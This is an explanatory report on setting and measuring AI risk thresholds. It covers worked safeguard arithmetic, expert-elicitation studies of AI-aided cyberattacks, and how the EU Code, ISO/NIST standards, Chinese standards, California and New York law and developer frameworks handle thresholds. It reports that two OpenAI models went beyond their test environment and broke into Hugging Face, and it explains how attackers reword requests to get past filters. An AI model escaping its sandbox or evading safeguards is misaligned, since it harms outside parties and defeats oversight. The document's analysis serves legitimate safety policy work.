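The result depends heavily on the success rate with help, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose the experts can only say that it lies between 3% and 10%.

| Success rate with full help | Added harm without safeguards | Share of help the safeguards must stop | Added harm if they stop 80% |
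|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $50 million | 40% | $10 million |
| 5% | $150 million | 80% | $30 million |
| 10% | $400 million | 92.5% | $80 million |

The requirement rises from 40% to 92.5%, so the share of help that can get through falls from 60% to 7.5%. This is an eightfold difference between two answers that the experts consider plausible. A developer that plans for 5% and is wrong could exceed its tolerance by $50 million a year. It can protect itself by planning for 10%, which is one way to create the kind of safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

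The 80% in the risk model is a share of attacks, but a safeguard test usually measures the share of requests blocked. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful requests, and each attacker makes up to five attempts, rewording the request after each block. If the attempts are independent, the filter stops all five only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so about two thirds of attackers get help. To stop 80% of attackers, the filter would have to block nearly 96% of requests. A developer that compares the 80% in its test report with the 80% in the risk model would wrongly conclude that it had met the requirement.

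### Where the estimates come from

No records link a model's benchmark score to the success of real attacks, so researchers ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting and combining their estimates (it is unrelated to eliciting a model's abilities in a test). *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this method on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group develops malware and installs it at a large US company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

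The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if this was the hardest puzzle their AI model could solve. They then discussed and revised their estimates. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

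Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups, and for a puzzle that took the fastest human team about four hours, the final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such a puzzle would help them a great deal. The second thought that isolated puzzles are a poor guide to real malware development, which is messier. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement, so Murray and colleagues suggest measuring the step more directly, for instance by comparing people who do the task with and without AI.

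A larger study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They calculated the yearly damage in each by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every step:

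P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(last step | the step before)

The vertical bar means "given that the attacker has completed". Because the probabilities are multiplied, small improvements at each step can greatly increase the overall chance of success. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, almost 8% succeed, two and a half times as many. Testing one skill at a time would easily miss this combined effect. Errors also multiply, so slightly overestimating the chance at each step can lead to a large overestimate of the overall chance.

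To find out how AI changes the factors, the researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for every factor and level of AI ability. Each set contained a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay in between. Repeating this process for the other eight scenarios would have been too slow, so a language model playing five different experts supplied those estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

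In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimate rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The researchers give two reasons. The simulated experts expected the AI tools of the time to hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than in the baseline, which lowered the averages without justification.

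Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario for small companies. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Overall, the humans expected a much larger increase in damage, in places more than ten times larger. The estimates for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore be too low. The human experts also made mistakes. For example, one gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase.

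The choice of benchmarks is another weak point, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, and phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase from the AI of the time. Murray and colleagues also did not model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that attackers could use a model's full abilities. They suggest adding, as safeguards improve, a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access to those full abilities, which is the role of the safeguards in the worked example.

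The study advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and the worked example shows why. If one group of experts expected $40 million of added harm and another expected ten times as much, the safeguards would have to stop 25% of AI's help to attackers by the first estimate and 92.5% by the second. The study is more useful for showing which steps of an attack AI affects most and where the experts disagree.

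One response is to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, and ask assessors to write down the assumptions behind each choice. They argue that traditional methods fit AI badly. Those methods combine the known failure rates of a system's parts, such as the generators, lines and breakers in a power grid. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts this way, and further training can change how it behaves.

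Bands reflect uncertainty more honestly, and they are enough when the estimate is far from the tolerance. If the added harm is between $1 million and $10 million, it is below a tolerance of $30 million. They are of little use when the estimate is close to the tolerance. In the worked example, the range of $50 million to $400 million fits within one order of magnitude, but the developer still would not know whether its safeguards had to stop 40% of the help or 92.5%.

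### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Because risk estimates are so uncertain, a developer might prefer to skip them and rely on the usual capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues compare these with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm directly. Capabilities are much easier to measure than risk. But capability thresholds for different dangers have no common unit, so a developer may tolerate far more expected harm from hacking than from persuasion without noticing. A capability threshold may also be too strict if the capability is unlikely to lead to harm.

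Besides relying on unreliable estimates, risk thresholds give companies a reason to underestimate risk, because a company may release a model only if its estimated risk is low. The uncertainty in the estimates makes this easy to do. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. Regulators could also have different people estimate different steps, so that no one person can control the overall estimate.

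They recommend that a company set a risk threshold, use a risk model to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed it, and make those its capability thresholds. The company would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions. In the worked example, a model without safeguards would reach the tolerance of $30 million once it raised the success rate from 2% to 2.6%. The developer would ask experts which hacking tasks a model would have to solve to have that effect, and require safeguards for any model that solves them.

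This division of labour is sensible because a test team can check whether a model solves a task but not whether it adds $30 million of harm. The uncertainty remains, though, because even a precise threshold such as "solves these five tasks" is only as good as the expert estimates behind the choice of tasks. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform the capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

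### Added risk compared with what?

The tolerance in the worked example covers only the harm that the model adds, which researchers call marginal risk. Using marginal risk makes sense for harms that existed before AI, because a developer is not responsible for the $100 million of damage that criminals would have caused anyway. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating it as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

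To calculate the added harm, the developer needs a baseline, which could be a world without AI, the world with its own current models, or the world with everyone's current models. For a single release, the last seems the most accurate, because withholding a new model prevents little harm if criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model.

Over many releases, though, this baseline has a serious fault: it rises with every model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each new model adds $25 million of yearly harm beyond that of the models already available. Each addition is below the $30 million tolerance, so no developer breaks its own rule, but after eight releases the yearly harm has tripled from $100 million to $300 million. Competition makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline,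 each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

A fixed baseline, such as the level of harm before criminals used AI, would show the total increase, but it gets harder to measure each year. Murray and colleagues based their baseline mostly on statistics from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI, and such figures soon go out of date. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to find fewer and fewer attacks that certainly involved no AI. Researchers may eventually have to recruit people and compare their performance with and without AI, which is expensive and, for state espionage, hardly possible.

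The two baselines measure different things, so one can't replace the other. A developer can reasonably assess how much its release would change the risk, but someone also has to track the total, and no single company can do that. Aviation avoids this problem by starting from the total. The objective of one accident per 10 million hours covers all of an aircraft's systems, and each failure condition gets a share of it. For AI, a regulator would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, despite certain disagreement over the shares.

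### The dispute over quantification

Some people think it is a mistake to derive thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, because nobody can check the predictions of AI risk models. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, acknowledge that a risk model cannot be shown to be valid without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

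Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily improve its estimates. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that might depend on each other, and most current models assume that none do. That assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Workshop participants worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy, because the results can change greatly with assumptions that have little evidence. No risk model covers every way things can go wrong, so its estimate may be only a lower bound on the risk.

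A numerical threshold can also make a political choice look like a technical finding. In February 2025, experts from AI companies, government bodies and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris. UK AISI and the OECD's account of the discussion, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports a warning that numbers can hide how far thresholds depend on value judgements. Some participants doubted that aviation was a useful model, because frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has countless uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. The nuclear comparison is a good reason to start working on estimates, but not to trust the first ones.

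Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, propose an alternative. They distinguish risk, where probability and severity can be estimated, from uncertainty, where at least one of them can't be estimated reliably. Many AI dangers involve uncertainty. We may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks, for example, without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. Drawing on a guide for policymakers supported by Mila, a Montreal research institute, they suggest that governments concentrate less on predicting probabilities and more on making society less vulnerable, keeping harm from spreading and preserving their own ability to adapt as they learn more.

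In the worked example, suppose that better backups reduced the cost of a successful attack from $5 million to $2 million. The added harm would fall by 60% whether AI raised the success rate to 3% or to 10%, and the damage from attacks without AI would also fall by 60%. A government can therefore act on this today without first settling which forecast of the success rate is right.

Reducing vulnerability is a good complement to risk estimates, but a developer still needs those estimates to decide whether to release a particular model. Even with backups, a model that raised the success rate to 10% would add $160 million of harm a year, over five times the tolerance. Governments also have limited money, and they need at least a rough idea of which dangers are largest to choose between backups, hospital preparedness and other protections.

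The main reply to the critics is that every release decision implies a tolerance for risk. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make these value judgements implicitly when they decide to develop or release a system, and Campos and colleagues add that outsiders usually cannot tell what the judgements are. In the worked example, a developer whose safeguards stop half of the help accepts $75 million of added harm a year if the success rate is 5%, and $200 million if it is 10%, whether or not it calculates the figure.

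This reply shows that developers can't avoid the judgement by avoiding numbers, and a published estimate at least lets critics identify the assumption they reject. But the reply doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough to serve as a rule. Jackson and colleagues think the required accuracy depends on the purpose. Two risk models that disagree widely about yearly damage may still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough to decide where to spend money. To enforce a threshold, a regulator may need a cautious upper estimate, which a model that leaves out some scenarios cannot provide. For now, an estimate above the tolerance is a fairly good reason to hold a release, but one below it is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

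## What do existing standards and laws require to be measured?

None of the main AI standards and laws sets a risk limit that general-purpose models must meet, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators publish such limits for their industries. Most require developers to assess risk but let them decide which quantity to measure and what level is too high. They differ in how much they specify about what a developer must measure, how to measure it, which value is acceptable, and what must happen when a result exceeds that value.

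### General risk management standards

ISO 31000, the general standard behind the five steps of risk management, applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. A typical recommendation is that an organisation should "specify the amount and type of risk that it may or may not take". The organisation itself has to supply the amount, type and unit that a test team would need.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority on matters of content because it focuses on protecting people. The choice of definition affects what a company measures. A developer using the ISO 31000 definition could treat a sycophantic chatbot as a threat to its reputation and count complaints in the press, whereas under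 Guide 51's definition it would have to find out how many users were harmed and how badly.

Guide 51 also asks for a risk to be evaluated twice, before and after safeguards are in place, so choosing the safeguards is a separate decision from releasing the product. The remaining risk has to be tolerable, which the guide defines as "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The guide gives no figure, so the developer of a crisis assistant would have to find out for itself what failure rate society accepts.

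IEC 31010 describes techniques for assessing risk and advises users to choose those that suit their situation. Other standards cover single techniques. IEC 61025, for instance, explains fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares such documents with the safety frameworks of five AI companies and finds that researchers have done little to establish whether the listed techniques work for the most advanced AI. To apply fault tree analysis, for example, a user would have to work out what counts as a failed part in a neural network.

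### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000 to AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it tells organisations to consider how they will define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, keep measurements consistent, and treat combinations of risks. These are good questions, and several match parts of the specification for the crisis metric. But a team could answer all of them whether it counted only missing helpline numbers or used clinicians and four levels of failure.

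ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and records. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets it. Like other ISO management standards, it requires an organisation to determine "what needs to be monitored and measured" and by which methods. The auditor checks that the company has done this and follows its own procedures, but the company sets its own thresholds. One company might hold back a model that fails in 1% of crisis conversations and another only at 10%, and both could be certified.

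Both standards are also limited because they were written mainly for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. A company can derive tests from the intended use of a program that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome listed under "measure" is a demonstration that a system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". However, the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so users have to set that limit themselves and choose the metric and the test.

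NIST's generative AI profile (2024) adds detail about what to measure by naming twelve risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to confabulation, NIST's term for confidently stated falsehoods. It also suggests that organisations set "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them when deciding whether to release a system. One of the twelve risks includes over-reliance on an AI system and emotional entanglement with it, so a developer that followed the profile would have had a reason to test for something close to GPT-4o's sycophancy nine months before the failed update. The developer would still have had to write the test and choose the threshold. NIST's later draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, helps only with the test.

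### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, shows that the level depends mostly on what a system is for. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk however many mistakes it makes, so assigning the level requires no measurement.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. The chapter goes further than any of the ISO, IEC and NIST documents on all four questions.

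Every company that signs the chapter has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It also has to look for other risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. A provider could argue that sycophancy, the problem with GPT-4o, falls outside the chapter. The Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models flatter their users too.

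**Risk tiers and acceptance criteria.** For each of the four risks, the Code requires the provider to define measurable tiers, which work like the capability thresholds described earlier. The provider must define them in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must always justify why its criteria keep each risk, and all of them together, at an acceptable level. This requires an argument linking the indicator to the risk, as Campos and colleagues want from developers. But the Code sets no tiers of its own and does not define "acceptable".

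**Forms of risk estimate.** The provider must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but it can choose the format. The Code permits ranges of percentages and euros, a matrix that combines words such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single score such as "moderate". Others can dispute an estimate of "between 1% and 3% a year, €20–60 million of damage" and compare it with a tolerance, but a score of "moderate" gives them almost nothing to check unless the provider also explains what would have made the risk "high". However, the Code also calls for state-of-the-art estimation methods and a description of the results, which gives the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, grounds to ask for more.

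When the provider compares the risks with its criteria, it must leave a **safety margin** for three kinds of error. The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, for instance when somebody connects it to better tools. The tests may have underestimated the model. And people may find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no formula for calculating it.

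The evaluation organisation METR has drafted a sample framework for companies that want to follow the Code, which illustrates how much they must decide for themselves. In the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this tier and that the suggested safeguards may not be sufficient.

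Suppose, with invented figures, that two providers adopt METR's tier and use the same 40 challenges. The first uses the measured score alone, so a model that solves up to 19 stays below the tier. The second requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below 50%, which allows only 13. A model that solves 16 would therefore need extra safeguards at the second provider but not at the first. Both could plausibly claim to follow the Code, although the AI Office might find that the first had no real safety margin. Neither has allowed for weak elicitation or later improvements, which might justify an even lower limit.

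The chapter is most specific about how to run evaluations, which need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. A provider can support this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, checks for test questions in the training data, and figures on how often human raters agree. External validity means that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test, which the provider might support by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

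Under the Code, testers must try at least as hard to elicit the model's capabilities as the attackers they are concerned about would, and must give the model the tools it will have in use. Twenty business days is considered adequate for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the provider cannot find any or the model is about as safe as an earlier one. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must give the AI Office the results, an explanation of the scoring, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs.

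A team that followed all this would complete most of a metric's specification. Construct validity gets less attention because the Code does not list it separately. A bias benchmark could give accurate, reproducible scores but mainly measure reasoning, as BBQ may do. A strict reading of external validity would cover part of this problem, since a test of the wrong property does not predict behaviour in use well.

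**Consequences.** If the risks are not acceptable, the provider must not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Code also requires a clear division of responsibility. A provider can meet this requirement partly by having a senior executive who does not run research or products monitor risk, much like the executive in the crisis example. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility.

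The Code has one rule that compares scores directly. A provider can skip parts of the process if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities and nothing else suggests a greater risk. This rule could produce the rising baseline described earlier, but the Code limits that effect by requiring a reference model either to predate the chapter or to have gone through the full assessment.

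### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

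The AI Office enforces the Act, and the Code is only a means of showing compliance with it. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its statement of objectives (reproduced in *Code of Practice*, Zacherl, 2025). A provider could therefore follow the Code and still have to defend its choice of tiers.

The AI Office needs enough staff to challenge many such choices. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the chapter's drafting had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's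 blog post and called on the office to use its powers more actively.

Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give companies more certainty, because a company that follows one can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes slow progress. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

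One harmonised standard now exists. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for high-risk AI and so belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 42001. The others are still in development, and as of October the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

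### China's standards

A Chinese industry standard for AI risk management, YD/T 7173-2026, took effect on 1 November 2026. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so companies do not have to adopt it unless another rule or a contract requires it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. 宋 (2026) describes its contents in the Yicai article *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*.

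Companies that develop or use AI have to analyse the risks they find and grade each as severe, high, medium or low. A risk is severe if it could halt an organisation's key business, leak critical data, seriously damage property or destroy the organisation's reputation. A small financial loss or minor damage to its reputation is a low risk. The standard calls unacceptable risks "hidden dangers" and classes them as major, moderate or general.

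The written descriptions make the grades better than bare labels. But the examples describe the size of the damage and not its probability, and they contain no amounts, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a loss of 5 million yuan is "small". The examples also concern harm to organisations. A company grading the harm from an AI system that encourages a suicidal user would have to find a suitable description elsewhere in the standard or write its own.

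The standard requires an AI system to be able to control risk in eight dimensions: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy protection and accountability. A checklist links types of risk to their sources and to the matching controls. Under application services, for example, the sources include failing to tell people about a model's limitations and processing personal data without consent. Most of the requirements 宋 describes concern whether a control is present. The standard calls for labels or watermarks on generated content under transparency, and for independent audits of the model under accountability. An assessor can easily check whether a watermark exists, but would have to devise a test to measure how often it survives editing. The academy plans trials in finance and medicine, which might produce such tests.

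China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is broader and serves as guidance. It covers risks in the technology itself, risks from its use and wider effects on society. Its principles grade risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The EU Code also lists the number of users as a source of risk. Neither document specifies how much stricter a limit should become as use grows.

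### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use, how they apply safeguards and how they involve outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and the results.

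SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also limits the causes, which include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that evades its developer's control. A risk tolerance combines a severity with a maximum probability, but the law sets only the severity, and the developer chooses both the tests and the thresholds. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would be far below the limit, as would a thousand separate suicides, because the limit applies to a single incident.

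The developer then has to keep to what it has published. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it. This makes voluntary thresholds binding, but it may discourage companies from setting precise ones, because a company that promises to hold back any model above a 1% failure rate is easier to sue than one that promises to "consider the results carefully".

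New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It takes much the same approach as California's law, requiring developers to publish safety protocols and setting fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could compare the companies' thresholds, but New York has not set a threshold for them.

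The laws and standards partly refer to each other for the missing details. In a clause that METR quotes, SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The EU Code also allows providers to rely on international standards where these cover the same topics. But the international standards leave the organisation to set its own criteria, so a developer that follows the references still has to rely on its own judgement.

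### Paperwork or outdated numbers?

Critics argue that process standards certify paperwork. A company can have complete records, a named risk officer and a valid certificate, and still release a dangerous model, because nobody has required a particular result. This criticism applies most to ISO/IEC 42001, and may also apply to the EU's first harmonised standard for AI, which also covers management. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues likewise found that risk management standards are often abstract. They thought more highly of the requirement that organisations justify their criteria and connect test results to likelihood and severity.

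Defenders reply that any fixed number would be out of date before a committee could adopt it. ISO reviews its standards every 5 years, and IEC every 3 to 12. The AI Act is good evidence for this view. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models exceeded when the law passed. By July 2025, the leaders of the Code's drafting group were warning that hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

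This argument is strong against putting test scores or amounts of computing power into law, but much weaker against a limit on harm. The aviation limit appears in guidance from 1988 and does not depend on how an aircraft works. A limit of, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident with more than 50 deaths would not become outdated when a new model solved a benchmark. The better objection is that nobody can yet estimate that probability well enough to enforce the limit, but developers who choose their own tiers face the same uncertainty.

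Rules can also contain numbers that describe the test instead of the result. For example, the EU Code's rules on protecting models from theft define one type of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This definition lets different security teams plan against the same attacker and does not favour any particular defence. Regulators could define standard test conditions for other risks in the same way, such as the education, time and budget of the novices in a study of biological weapons. They would have to revise these definitions occasionally, and the drafting group's leaders have recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years.

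The paperwork is also more useful when a regulator can use it. The EU Code requires a provider to state what conditions would invalidate its safety argument, supply samples of the model's answers and keep its documentation for at least ten years. The AI Office can compare these records with its own tests and with other providers' records. An ISO certificate does not give the public such access. The criticism therefore applies less to the Code than to the management standards, provided the AI Office has enough qualified staff to read the records.

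The table compares the instruments on the four questions.

| Instrument | What to measure | How to measure it | Acceptable value | What follows if a result exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Effects on the organisation's objectives | User decides | User decides | User chooses, for example more safeguards or further analysis |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Harm, before and after safeguards | User decides | What society tolerates; no figure | User reduces the risk until it is tolerable |
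| IEC 31010 | User decides | Choice of described techniques | None | Not covered |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Consequences and likelihood, as the user defines them | List of questions to settle | User decides | As in ISO 31000 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | User decides and documents | User decides and documents | User decides | User corrects departures from its own system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Safety and other qualities of a trustworthy system | General guidance | User's own tolerance | User decides whether to proceed |
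| NIST generative AI profile | Twelve named risks | Suggested actions | User's own minimum thresholds | Review before release |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks and any others found | Rules on validity, reproducibility, elicitation and outside evaluators | Provider's own measurable tiers, with a safety margin | No release until the risk is acceptable |
| YD/T 7173-2026 | Listed risk sources and controls in eight dimensions | Method table and checklist | Four grades described in words | Company classifies the danger and reports its response |
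| China's Framework 2.0 | Risks from the technology, its use and its wider effects | Grading by setting, capability and scale | No figure | Recommended countermeasures |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, with a numerical definition of severity | Developer's published method | Developer's own thresholds | Developer's own safeguards; fines for breaking its framework |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Developer's published method | Developer's own thresholds | Developer's own safeguards; fines for violations |

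## How measurable are AI developers' own thresholds?

The EU, California and New York let AI developers choose their own thresholds, so any figures missing from the law would have to come from the developers' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a public document in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it watches for and explains what it will do if a model has them. Most of the numbers in these frameworks describe the attacker or the size of the disaster, and few frameworks give a test score that obliges the developer to act.

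### Biological and cyber thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It issued five versions between February and July 2026 and still listed the fifth as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with those that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta adopted in 2025. The wording of all the thresholds has been shortened.

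| Framework | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | None | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as those introduced in May 2025 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
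| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Tighter security, and a written safety argument before general release |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | The model lets people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact | The model automates a complete break-in to a company network protected to best-practice standards | No release if the model helps significantly; no further development if it would uniquely make the attack possible |

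Two test teams would have to agree on what "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" mean before they could apply most of these thresholds in the same way. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like California's law, this definition sets a level of severity but no maximum probability. Meta's cyber threshold is the easiest to test because it describes an event. A team could build a well-defended network and see whether the model breaks in, although the team would still have to decide what counts as best practice and how many attempts to allow.

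OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use test scores as early warnings. OpenAI's framework provides for slower expert studies and quick automated tests, for which the company sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand. An internal safety group then weighs all the evidence. Google DeepMind has similar "alert thresholds". Neither framework includes the threshold scores, so outsiders don't know what results would trigger a warning.

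Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this odd in his discussion of the August 2026 report (*Anthropic Risk Report*). He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to warrant one, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic still restricts cyber use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports stronger cyber capabilities than those of any model the company had previously released. The two are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for general use. Because of the increased capabilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable's filters, so they block some harmless requests. A separate compliance framework covers the company's duties under the EU Code, which include assessing the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

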